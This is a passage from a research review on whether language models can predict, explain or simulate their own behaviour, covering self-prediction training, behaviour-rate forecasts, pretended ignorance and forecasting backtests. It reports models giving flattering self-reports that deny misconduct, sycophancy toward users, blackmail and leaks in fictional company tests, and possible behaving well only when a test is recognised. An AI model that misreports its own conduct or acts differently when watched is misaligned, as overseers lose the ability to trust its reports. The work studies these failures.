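These null results are consistent with the shortcut, though neither the paper nor either side in the comments makes that connection. In the main experiment, a model can succeed by answering the quoted prompt, and there it has an advantage over outsiders. The advantage disappears when a condition can change the answer, as we would expect if it came from answering the quoted prompt and not from simulating the situation.

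The inference is weak, though. The published figures cover only Llama's reactions to "Are you sure?", with GPT-4o as the outsider. Llama's reactions may also be so erratic that no predictor could get far above 75%, which would leave little room for an advantage. The task also differs from the main experiment in more than its condition, because a model's reaction to a challenge may take several sentences, with an apology and some reconsidering. A model might therefore attempt the simulation and fail because the reaction is too long, as with the detective stories.

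By contrast, the condition seems to have affected GPT-5.2's predictions of its own reasoned decisions. But GPT-5.2 had not gone through this training, so the result isn't evidence of what the training teaches.

### Experiments that could separate the two views

The simplest experiment is to remove the hypothetical wording. Researchers could ask a model both the hypothetical question and the direct version, "What is the second letter of the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji?", before and after self-prediction training. They would check each answer against the second letter of the country that the model actually names.

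The untrained model's scores would test Ruthenis's explanation based on confusion. If the model does well without the frame and badly with it, the frame was the obstacle, and training probably helped by teaching the model to ignore it. If it does badly either way, training must have taught it something else, such as how to find a letter in a word it has not written. The trained model scoring clearly better with the frame than without it would be hard to reconcile with the shortcut. Equal scores would show only that the words "if you were asked" make no difference, which a co-author has already granted.

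A more informative experiment would add conditions that change the answer. For example, researchers could train a model only on plain "if you were asked" questions, then ask it: "If you were asked which animal barks, and had to reply with one word of French, what would be the second letter of your response?" The right reply is "h", from "chien". A model that ignores the hypothetical, including the condition about French, will reply "o", from "dog". The share of such replies is the model's collapse rate.

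A model could still pass this test by rewording the question slightly better, as "What is the second letter of the French word for 'dog'?" Any model that knows French could do this, so passing is weak evidence of self-knowledge. A harder test needs conditions whose effect depends on the particular model, such as a user's insistence or an irrelevant detail about a loan applicant. Christian and Mazor's decisions with and without race and gender would work well because the model's real answer under the condition is on record. In the comments, one of the researchers suggested another case, in which a model rates a text and then names the three words whose deletion would change its rating most. Anyone can then delete those words and ask for a new rating.

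If self-trained models beat equally trained outsiders on such questions, the shortcut could not explain their advantage. If they instead gave the answer they give without the condition, and did so more often than before training, that would be good evidence that the training had taught them to skip words like "if you were asked".

Archimedes also proposed comparing the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute while processing a text) on the direct and hypothetical versions of a question. Finding "Honduras" partway through the layers on the hypothetical version would support the two-step account but not settle the dispute, because a model that skips the frame also has to compute "Honduras". The French question would be more useful. If the layers first produce "dog" and the model then answers "o", it has skipped the condition. If they produce "chien", the condition has affected the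 answer computed internally.

### What counts as privileged access

Even if these experiments favoured the shortcut explanation, a trained model would still predict itself better than the outsiders in the study did. Whether this counts as privileged access depends on which outsiders we compare it with. Binder and colleagues say a model has privileged access to a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data does not. In practice, they gave the stronger model examples of the first model's behaviour instead of its full training data.

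Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, think a model should be compared with one nearly identical to it. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and Llama may predict itself better simply because no other model in the study is as similar to it. This is a more rigorous form of Archimedes's point about regressions.

The researchers tested the idea on 21 open models without any self-prediction training. Each test item was a pair of slightly different sentences, only one of which was grammatical. The researchers measured how much more probability each model assigned to one sentence than the other, and separately asked the model about the sentences' grammar. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. If a model had privileged access, its stated judgments should have tracked its own probabilities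 better than they tracked those of a nearly identical model.

A model's judgments matched another model's probabilities more closely when the two models were more alike, but using the same model for both did not improve the match further. Even within a single model, the correlations were weak, never exceeding 0.25. The result was the same when models had to choose the next word in Wikipedia articles, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

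This identifies a missing control but does not refute the earlier findings, since Song and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may explain the difference. If a twin of Llama, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama as well as Llama predicts itself, the advantage would come from similarity and not from being the same model. However, the control would not test whether models skip the hypothetical frame, because a twin that skipped it would usually pick the same country as Llama.

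Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, add a condition about computation. They say a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They were responding to a looser definition, which counts an accurate self-report as introspection if the internal state helped to cause it. They object that under this definition, a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer someone else has used on them and concludes that they have a fever would be introspecting.

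Their experiments show that a self-report can easily seem more accurate than it is. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature setting was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after writing a sentence meant to be crazy and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models shown the same prompt and sentence.

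Self-prediction does poorly on a strict reading of this definition. Someone who wants to know the second letter of Llama's answer can run Llama on the prompt and look. This takes about as much compute as asking Llama the hypothetical question and is far more reliable, since Llama's self-predictions are right only about half the time. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite the fine-tuning results as evidence of privileged self-access, presumably because they have in mind an outsider who can't run Llama. Whether the results count as privileged access therefore depends on what the outsider is allowed to do.

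Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access would not be enough for introspection. Everything a language model does depends on its hidden states, the internal results that its layers pass on. When it judges whether a film review is positive, it uses hidden states that represent the review's tone, and nobody calls this introspection. Singh and colleagues compare introspection to reflection, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses values stored in memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A model can simulate itself without such descriptions of its hidden states.

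They also show that, as with the shortcut, a model can pass a test of introspection without examining itself. In one test from earlier work, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's hidden states, and the model learned from examples to predict the groups. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input words did as well as the model or better. In another test, models had to report whether someone had tampered with their hidden states. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could often do this, but they also reported tampering when the prompt merely told them that they were obsessed with some topic. They may have been detecting something unusual rather than a change to their hidden states.

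Some self-knowledge doesn't require such an examination. Singh and colleagues distinguish the inner monitoring they ask about from "transparent" procedures such as Evans's. On this view, skipping "if you were asked" and considering the question itself is a good way for a model to find out what it would say. The exception is when the hypothetical also changes the situation, for instance by adding a user who keeps insisting that the model is wrong.

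## Asking a model how it would behave

Binder and colleagues mostly asked models about a single reply to a single prompt. Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies, such as how often a model gives in when a user disputes a correct answer, and compared what the models said they would do with what they did. Developers would like to trust such statements because asking a model a question is much faster and cheaper than watching it work through long tasks with tools.

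### From behaviour to a score

The study used nine behavioural evaluations. Six measured conduct that most people would call bad: giving in to pushback, lying under pressure, earning more exam points by choosing an answer the model believes is wrong, using a forbidden tool, breaking an airline's rules for an insistent customer, and resorting to blackmail, leaks or more harmful acts in a fictional company. The other three measured bias in decisions about people, how often the airline agent passed a customer to a human, and accuracy on exam questions.

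Blandfort and Pawar divided each evaluation into *conditions*, groups of test items for which they could measure a rate. In the pushback evaluation, each condition is an exam subject. A model answered 20 multiple-choice questions in the subject, and a user then insisted that a different option was right. The rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned. If it got 16 questions right and gave up 4 of those answers, its rate is 25%.

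In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to predict its rates. The simplest method described the situation and asked in how many of 100 such cases "you" would change the answer. The fifteen prediction methods differed in what information they supplied, whom the question was about, and whether it asked for a percentage or a choice between two situations. Some did not query the model. The twelve model entries came from six labs. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning.

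Each model's score is the correlation (*r*) between its predicted and actual rates of giving in across subjects, which ranges from −1 to +1. A high score means that the model predicted higher rates for the subjects in which it gave in more often, even if the predicted rates themselves were wrong. For example, a model with true rates of 20%, 30% and 40% that predicts 0%, 10% and 20% scores +1. A model that predicts 0% for every subject scores zero because its predictions don't distinguish between subjects.

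Measured rates depend partly on chance, especially with only 20 questions per subject, so even someone who knew a model's true tendencies exactly would not predict the measurements perfectly. The *noise ceiling* is the correlation that person would reach, which the researchers estimated by simulating repeated measurements. If the ceiling is 0.8, a score of 0.4 is half the best achievable score. The researchers dropped cases in which the measurements were too noisy or the model's behavior never varied. For instance, GPT-5.5 took the harmful action in none of the 24 versions of the fictional-company scenarios, so there was no ordering to predict.

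### Self-reports and their controls

The table gives average correlations with the target model's measured behaviour.

| Information supplied | Whose behaviour the question is about | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | "Capable AI agents in general" | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model itself | +0.19 |
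| The same record, read by Claude Sonnet 4 | The target model | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | "Capable AI agents in general" | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each asked about itself | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | No question asked | +0.53 |

Models that had only a description were almost useless at predicting their own behaviour, partly because they denied it outright. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would abandon 0% of its correct answers in every subject, and every model denied that it would ever use the forbidden tools. Asking which of two situations was more likely to lead to the behaviour worked better, at +0.22, perhaps because the model then doesn't have to state how often it would happen.

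Showing the model the exact test items raised the score to +0.24, about a quarter of the noise ceiling in a typical case. This is not good evidence of even modest self-knowledge, because a control that asked the same question about AI agents in general, with the same items, produced a score at least as high. The difference between the two scores is within the range of chance, and the confidence interval allows a self-knowledge advantage of at most 0.03.

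The +0.35 for other models' answers is slightly inflated by averaging, which cancels out individual mistakes. A fairer comparison checks one model's answers against every model's behaviour. Each model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour.

Records of past behaviour gave the same result. Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of a model's record than the model itself did, but it might just be better at reading records. So Blandfort and Pawar also had six models read their own and one another's records. From these, the models predicted their own remaining rates (+0.24) no better than one another's (+0.25).

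The failures could also have come from poor descriptions that made models think of different situations from the ones in the tests. To check, the researchers had another model write new scenarios from the same descriptions and measured how the models behaved in them. The self-reports mostly didn't match behaviour in these scenarios any better than in the original tests.

### Why this is substitution

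Suppose a model reads an exam question and a user's objection, and has to say how likely it would be to back down. If it treated the hypothetical as a direct question, it would answer the exam question or reply to the user. This failure is almost impossible to observe here because the model must answer with a single percentage. The model could still act out the situation internally and report the result, which is called self-simulation. Its answers should then match its own behaviour clearly better than other models' behaviour, and they don't.

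The answers look more like replies to a third question, about how AI assistants behave or ought to behave, which makes this a case of substitution. A model could have learned a general theory of this from the many texts about AI assistants in its training data. It has had much less reason to learn about itself, because little of what training rewards depends on predicting its own behavior, as *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) also argues.

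Models do respond to the word "you". Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the question, from the model to a typical assistant. With "you", 72% of the answers were exactly zero, compared with 49% for the typical assistant. A model tended to state a policy when asked about itself, in effect "I would not". When asked about assistants in general, the same model estimated a frequency, reasoning for instance that a typical assistant gives a lot of weight to a user's confidence.

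The researchers then tested whether models drew on any self-knowledge when the question was about "you" rather than assistants in general. If they did, a model that behaves worse than its peers should have given a higher rate for itself than for assistants in general, at least relative to its other answers. The correlation between these two differences was −0.02, and three other versions of the test gave values between −0.03 and +0.05. So the word "you" changed the answers but didn't bring them closer to the model's own behaviour.

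There was one hint that models partly answer questions even when asked only to predict performance on them. When models saw exam questions and predicted how well another named model would do, their predictions fitted their own accuracy (+0.28) better than the other model's (+0.21). Reading the questions may have led the models to start answering them, which then influenced their predictions. But this result came from the data used to develop the methods, and the models' related advantage in predicting themselves nearly disappeared on the held-out test data.

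### The flattering shift

Asking models about "you" rather than AI agents in general consistently shifted the overall level of their predictions, which correlation does not measure. On the six evaluations of bad conduct, models that had only a description put their own rate 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. When they had the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a higher rate is better, models rated themselves 7 points above the general agent. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparisons.

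Answers to the general question were also usually closer to the truth. Across all nine evaluations, models understated their own measured rates by an average of 19 points when they had only a description, and by 7 points when the question was about AI agents in general. The exception was the evaluation of lying under pressure, where models shown the exact items overestimated how often they would lie, so the flattering answer was more accurate.

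Explaining what the test measured made the denial stronger. For the exam that offered points for wrong answers, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first predicted an average rate of 75%. When the prompt explained that the behaviour in question was choosing a wrong answer to earn points, its prediction fell to zero. More information about a test can therefore make a self-report less accurate if it also makes the behaviour sound worse.

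### Where there was little to know

A model can't show self-knowledge on a test where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of a model's reliable variation is its own with the formula

model-specific share = 1 − (*r* with other models' average behaviour ÷ noise ceiling)²

If other models' average rates correlate at 0.6 with a model's rates and the ceiling is 0.9, the other models account for (0.6 ÷ 0.9)², or about 0.44, of the predictable variation. The share they leave unexplained is about 0.56.

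The share was only about 0.04 on exam accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard, and about 0.10 on the exam with points for wrong answers. Failing to beat the general question on these two evaluations is therefore only weak evidence about self-knowledge. The share was intermediate for pushback and lying, and much higher for the forbidden tools (0.62), the airline agent's transfers (0.69), biased decisions (0.76) and the airline's rules (about 0.97). Self-reports from a description didn't help on these last four either, where correlations ranged from −0.11 to +0.08.

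The airline results are weaker evidence than the high shares suggest, because each comes from only seven test conditions and the "exact item" shown to a model was only the start of a long conversation. The bias evaluation is a better test because it had 33 conditions and its items were complete. In that evaluation, the question about the model and the question about AI agents in general both scored +0.26.

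Even so, the models' answers added some information. After the researchers removed what other models' behaviour could predict, self-predictions made from the exact items still had a correlation of +0.15 with behaviour on the bias evaluation and +0.21 on pushback. This might be a trace of self-knowledge, or it could equally come from a sensible reading of the items that the average of the other models doesn't capture.

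Larger models showed no clear improvement. Only four evaluations allowed a fair comparison, because the frontier models rarely misbehaved on several of the others. On those four, the frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', but the interval, from −0.12 to +0.17, is wide enough to include a real improvement. When the frontier models saw the exact items, their predictions matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they matched their own.

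The study couldn't detect *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used for real, and this affects every comparison. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, an honest account of its usual behaviour would look like a mistake.

### Training on a model's own record

Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each of four models said "yes" to thousands of questions about its attitudes and behaviour. They then fine-tuned each model on examples that showed several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 it would answer with "yes". The test used how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when that means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no", which varies a lot between models.

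On 40 categories of questions kept out of training, the correlation between the predicted and actual size of this gap rose from −0.17 to about +0.72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from +0.76 to about +0.95 for Gemma-4-31B. The gap itself also changed during training, by an average of 0.05 for Gemma and 0.27 for Llama-3.3-70B.

Training can also make a model easier to predict without any self-knowledge. Llama's self-reports on the bias evaluation improved by 0.22 after training on its rates. But the average behaviour of other models also predicted the trained Llama better, by 0.13, because Llama had become more typical. Only the remaining 0.09 could reflect better self-knowledge. All four models had a remaining gain on the bias evaluation, the largest being Gemma's at 0.29, but there was no consistent gain on pushback or exam accuracy.

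Training on single replies, the method Binder and colleagues used, raised Llama's accuracy in predicting such replies from 45.8% to 73.6% but barely changed its self-reports about tendencies (+0.18 to +0.19).

Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason, which they label as interpretation. When a model reads a prompt, it computes something about its coming reply, and fine-tuning only has to teach it to report this. But it does not compute, in any one conversation, how often it gives in across hundreds of them, so training can only add a memorised fact about that kind of situation, which won't carry over to other kinds. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* recounts an earlier result that fits this account. Laine and colleagues found that models were fairly good at predicting their own outputs, but barely above chance at predicting which of two equally applicable rules they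 would follow.

### Explanations that help an outsider

Other researchers have found models' statements about themselves more informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's explanation of one decision helps predict its next one. A model reads a short description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model is given the description and the decision, and predicts what the first will decide about another patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it.

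The researchers ran this test on 18 models with 7,000 pairs of cases, including medical, business and moral decisions. Explanations from every model helped, raising the outsiders' accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Since an outsider who is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

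If the explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 82%, it corrects 7 of every 25 errors, a normalised gain of 28%. The models' actual gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%.

The researchers also included a control with much the same purpose as the question about AI agents in general. They replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had made the same decision. In all five families, a model's own explanations were more helpful, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from another family. Some of the advantage may come from written reasoning that only the model itself had access to. But the Gemma 3 models, which produce no such reasoning, also had an advantage, the smallest of the five.

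Little of the benefit depends on which model wrote the explanation. Another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the gain, depending on the model family. Someone who reads a model's explanation that a patient's chest pain and age point to heart disease learns mostly how models in general reason about such patients.

Between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five outside predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, with an average normalised gain of 6%, and most on diabetes cases, with 42.8%.

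Hong and Roth (2026) ran a related test with both human and model predictors, using follow-up questions to general-knowledge problems. Mayne and colleagues cite its results as positive too.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Researchers can also ask a model to predict its own behavior. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Behave as Claimed?*, gave models five worked examples and a new question, then asked: "What if I remove the last example, can you answer correctly?" They then removed the example and checked whether the model got the question right. They counted a claim as accurate if the model said yes and succeeded, or said no and failed.

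The models behaved very differently from one another, although their average score of 52% looks like guessing. On arithmetic problems, Mistral-7B always predicted that it would answer correctly, so its score of 38% was its accuracy. Llama3.1-8B always predicted that it would answer incorrectly, so its score of 52% was its error rate. Neither score measures whether the model could tell which questions it would get wrong.

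GPT-4.1 did better. On trivia questions, its claims about whether it would answer correctly were accurate 83% of the time. On 51% of questions it said yes and then answered correctly, so on another 32% it said no and then answered incorrectly. Always saying yes would have been accurate at most 68% of the time, and always saying no at most 49%, so its claims did help predict which questions it would get right. But Shi and colleagues didn't ask other models to make the same predictions, and a model that can recognise obscure trivia questions might have done as well.

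The test also doesn't show whether models took the missing example into account, because removing one of five examples makes little difference. Shi and colleagues reported five models' accuracy on the arithmetic problems with five examples and with four, and each model's accuracy differed by less than five percentage points. A model could therefore ignore the words about removing an example, consider only whether it can answer the question, and be right nearly as often.

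*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) avoids this problem by asking models directly whether an edit to a prompt would change their response. In one of its examples, models predict no change, but the edit changes the answer from 623 to 622. Training improved these predictions, but the paper interprets the gains as better knowledge of how models behave, not as special access to the causes of their own answers.

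*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether models have special access to their own behaviour by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict both themselves and each other. Each model became much better at predicting itself, but the other model, trained on the same data, predicted it just as well. This matches Binder and colleagues' null result on "Are you sure?", where the hypothetical condition could also change the answer.

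Models also have trouble when they have to come up with the change themselves. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), models had to say how an input would need to differ for them to answer differently. Some struggled to produce such an input, and when models did produce one, their actual answer to it often contradicted their reasoning.

### Whether the findings conflict

The positive results mostly come from different tasks than Blandfort and Pawar's. In the heart disease test, the model explains a decision it has already made rather than answering a hypothetical question, and an outsider makes the prediction. The outsider knows that decision and has to predict a single answer to a very similar case, while Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across groups of situations. Also, a model doesn't look bad if it says it took a patient's age into account, but it would if it answered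 honestly about lying or blackmail.

The two studies agree that most of the useful content is general. Another model's explanation is nearly as good as the model's own, and a question about AI agents in general is as good as a question about "you". But Mayne and colleagues found a small, consistent advantage for a model's own explanations, while Blandfort and Pawar found no clear advantage for its own predictions. Both could be right if models have some access to what drives a particular decision but know little about their habits.

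*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* gives this idea limited support, using a test that doesn't ask models to describe themselves. Models faced a multiple-choice question they had answered in an earlier conversation, without any record of their answer. The prompt said, truthfully or not, that this answer had been wrong and told them to choose a different one. A model that can predict its own answer can avoid repeating it. Several recent models changed their answers more often than when the prompt said only that the answer had been lost. The paper interprets this cautiously because, in most cases, the models might have used another strategy, such as choosing more randomly.

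The best evidence that a model can describe its own habits comes from an experiment described by Singh and colleagues. Researchers fine-tuned models to make choices according to randomly chosen preferences, then asked them in a fresh conversation how much each factor had counted. The models' reports correlated with the factors' real weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without the fine-tuning did no better than chance, so general knowledge about AI assistants can't explain the result. The fine-tuned models may still not have been introspecting, because the fine-tuning could have stored a fact about the preferences along with the preferences themselves.

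## Asking a model to answer as if it did not know something

People who learn how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, even when they try to correct for this hindsight bias. They are better at acting ignorant. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Matan Mazor, Chaz Firestone and Ian Phillips showed 1,001 adults the solution to a game, such as the hidden word in Hangman, and asked them to play as if they had not seen it. The pretenders needed about as many guesses as players who really hadn't seen the solution, and other people couldn't tell that they were pretending.

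Researchers can test how well a language model pretends not to know something by comparing its answers with those it gives when it really doesn't know. The same comparison is impossible with a recruiter, who can't unlearn an applicant's race and decide again. If the fact is in the prompt, researchers can delete it and ask again in a new conversation. If the fact comes from training, they can use the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data end, because the model doesn't know about later events. Two studies from January 2026 each used one of these methods.

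### Decisions about people

Christian and Mazor took their loan and promotion decisions from a 2023 dataset on discrimination by language models. They kept 65 scenarios in which "yes" is the good outcome for the person. In the original dataset, other words changed along with race and gender. For example, a 60-year-old military recruit was "elderly" in the version about a white woman and "young" in the version about a Black woman. Christian and Mazor therefore turned each scenario into a template in which only the race, the gender and the matching grammar varied. Four races and two genders gave 520 prompts. To get each model's blind answers, they used another 65 prompts that left out race and gender and referred to the person as "they".

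The two models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, had to answer yes or no, but the researchers recorded how strongly each one leaned. Before a model picks its next word, it gives every candidate a score called a *logit*, and a higher score means a higher probability. Subtracting the logit for "no" from the logit for "yes" gives the natural logarithm of the odds:

lean = logit(yes) − logit(no) = ln(probability of yes ÷ probability of no)

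A lean of 0 means both answers are equally likely. At +1, "yes" is about 2.7 times as likely as "no", and at +3 it is about 20 times as likely.

For each of the 520 prompts, the researchers measured how far the model's lean was from its lean on the same scenario without race and gender. The table shows the average distance in logits.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
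| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Race and gender changed the answers considerably even with no instruction. A distance of 1.34 logits multiplies or divides the odds of a "yes" by about 4, and one of 3.85 by about 47. Every instruction increased the distance. The hypothetical question "What would your decision have been if you didn't know", followed by the two facts, increased it most, to 9.24 logits, which puts the odds off by a factor of about 10,000.

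### Why this is overcorrection

Both models overcorrected when asked to answer as if they didn't know. Qwen's average distance from the blind answer rose from 1.34 logits with no instruction to 5.46 with the hypothetical, so its answers must have moved by at least the difference, 4.12 logits on average. By the same reasoning, GPT-4.1's answers moved by at least 5.39 logits on average. If the models had collapsed the hypothetical into the direct question by ignoring the words "if you didn't know", they would have given the same answers as with no instruction, and the distances would have stayed at 1.34 for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1.

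A "yes" usually became much more likely when the prompt asked what the decision would have been, particularly in scenarios where the blinded model would have said "no". In one scholarship scenario, the hypothetical question also reversed GPT-4.1's gender bias. The model favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits on average without an instruction, and female applicants by 1.95 with the hypothetical question.

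Christian and Mazor point out that people in this position can't remove the knowledge itself, so they have to guess how biased they are and adjust for it. A model that did the same but overestimated its bias would overshoot in this way. But the averages can't rule out substitution, in which the model answers a question about what a generous or fair-minded person would decide, because that could also produce a general shift towards "yes".

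The wording could also push a model towards "yes" when there is nothing to ignore. Researchers could test this by asking the same question after the version without race and gender, where any change in the answer would come from the wording alone. The problem is greater for Qwen, because the researchers wrote the opening words of its reply, and those words differed between instructions.

A large distance in logits also doesn't always mean a different decision. A model that moves from +5 to +14 goes from 99.3% "yes" to almost exactly 100%, and the applicant gets the loan either way. The 9.24 figure therefore overstates the practical effect on GPT-4.1, although the shift in scenarios where the blind answer was "no" suggests that some decisions did change.

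Some biases between groups shrank even as the distances grew. This can happen because a model that treats all groups alike may still be far from how it would treat them if it were blind. Suppose the blind lean is 0, and a model leans −1 for a white applicant and +2 for a Black one. The average distance from the blind lean is 1.5, and the gap between the applicants is 3. If an instruction moves the leans to +8 and +9, the gap falls to 1 but the average distance rises to 8.5.

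Both models still favoured Black applicants under each of the first three instructions, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly when it was told to ignore gender or imagine not knowing it.

The redacted version in the last row of the table did better on this measure. The researchers asked the model to rewrite the scenario without race and gender, inserted a correct rewrite as if the model had produced it, and told the model to imagine that it had never seen the original. Differences between groups were too small to detect. But the answers were still further from the blind answers than those given with no instruction, and GPT-4.1 was more positive than when blind, while Qwen was more negative. The models already had the correct rewrite, so their difficulty was not in working out what the scenario would look like without race and gender.

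### Taking the user's side

A second experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over how soon to wash the dishes, with one paragraph from each party's point of view. Each prompt contained both paragraphs, one labelled "my side" and the other "their side". They swapped the labels and the order to make 240 prompts, and asked the model whose side it would take.

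They then compared how strongly each model supported a position when the user held it and when the other party held it. A model that doesn't know which party is the user can't favour the user, so the difference should be zero. It was 16.10 logits for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them.

One of the instructions was "Answer as if you didn't know which party was me." The models mostly corrected too little. Qwen's bias stayed above 11 logits under every instruction, so none of them removed even a third of it. GPT-4.1 still favoured the user by 2.5 to 6.6 logits under every instruction except a plain request not to be sycophantic, which produced a bias of 5.94 logits against the user.

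Similar hypotheticals led to overcorrection in one experiment and a weak response in the other. The difference may come partly from the measures, since a shift towards "yes" for every applicant adds to the distance in the first experiment, while a shift that affects both versions of a dispute equally cancels out in the second. The results still rule out that models ignore such conditions altogether.

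### Asking a blinded copy

A model can find out how it would actually answer without certain information if it can send a prompt that omits that information to a fresh copy of itself. The copy receives only what the model sends. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for this.

The models used the tool selectively but not often. GPT-4.1 called it in 35% of cases when asked what it would have decided without knowing race and gender, compared with 3% when given no instruction. Qwen called it in 8% and 0% of cases. The redactions were also imperfect. In response to the hypothetical question, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender to its copy, but it used gendered pronouns in 18% of its calls, and Qwen did so in 65%. Sometimes a model sent the scenario without the question, although the copy had no access to the rest of the conversation.

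To study what models do with a blind answer, the researchers removed the problem of redaction. They gave each model a conversation in which it had already sent a correctly redacted prompt and received "yes" or "no" back. They then combined the two possibilities:

P(yes) = P(copy says yes) × P(yes after the copy's yes) + P(copy says no) × P(yes after the copy's no)

For example, if the copy answers "yes" 70% of the time, and the model answers "yes" 95% of the time after a "yes" from the copy and 10% of the time after a "no", the model's overall probability of answering "yes" is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 69.5%. A model that always repeated the copy's answer would reproduce the blind probability exactly.

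Both models mostly accepted the copy's answer. In the decisions about people, this brought them closer to their blind answers than they had been with no instruction, and Christian and Mazor no longer found a significant bias for or against any group. The copy supplied the blind answer, so the models had not become better at imagining ignorance themselves. But the result suggests they had failed earlier because they couldn't work out the blind answer, not because they were unwilling to give it.

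In the disputes, the copy received neutral labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q" instead of "my side" and "their side". GPT-4.1 accepted its copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% of the time when it did not. For Qwen, the rates were 94% and 89%. (The paper also gives an overall rate of 85% for Qwen, which is lower than both, so the figures must contain an error or cover different cases.) Both models still favoured the user, though much less than with the instructions alone.

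Christian and Mazor conclude that both models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", because they overruled an unbiased verdict that was available to them. That description is stronger than the evidence supports. GPT-4.1 also overruled 17% of the verdicts that favoured the user, so only the extra 7 percentage points among verdicts against the user suggest favouritism. Those extra overrides could come from the same bias towards the user that affects its ordinary answers, which the copy's verdict only partly offsets. The method does provide a record in which anyone can see that the model's answer differed from the copy's.

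### Forecasting events that have already happened

The second study concerns knowledge from training, which researchers can't remove by editing the prompt. This is a problem when they test models as forecasters. Waiting for real events takes months or years, so many researchers use *backtesting*, in which a model forecasts events whose outcomes are already known. If the events happened before the model's knowledge cutoff, the model may recall the outcomes from training. One proposed solution is to tell it to use only what was known before an earlier date.

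In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can answer as if they did not know something. They gave nine models 477 yes/no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. 201 of the questions were resolved before every model's training cutoff, so all the models could have seen the outcomes in training. The other 276 were resolved after every model's cutoff, so none of the models could have seen the outcomes. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, which was before any of the questions were resolved.

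The models gave probabilities, which the researchers marked with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

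If pretended ignorance worked like real ignorance, the scores under the instruction should be equally good on both sets of questions. Li and colleagues therefore measured

gap = average Brier score on the later questions − average Brier score on the earlier questions

A positive gap means the model did better on the questions whose answers it was supposed to set aside. Suppose a model scores 0.10 on the earlier questions without the instruction, 0.17 on them with it, and 0.24 on the later questions. The instruction has then closed half of the 0.14 gap.

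In the experiment, the instruction closed 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions, leaving a gap of 0.010, but only 33% for questions about politics and geopolitics, leaving a gap of 0.111. Li and colleagues suggest that models memorize elections and wars more firmly because the press covers them heavily, but they did not test this explanation.

These models forecast less accurately when told to forget certain information, as the instruction required, but still more accurately than models that never had it. The drop suggests that they did not skip the hypothetical, since their accuracy would not have changed if they had skipped it.

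### Clean reasoning and leaked outcomes

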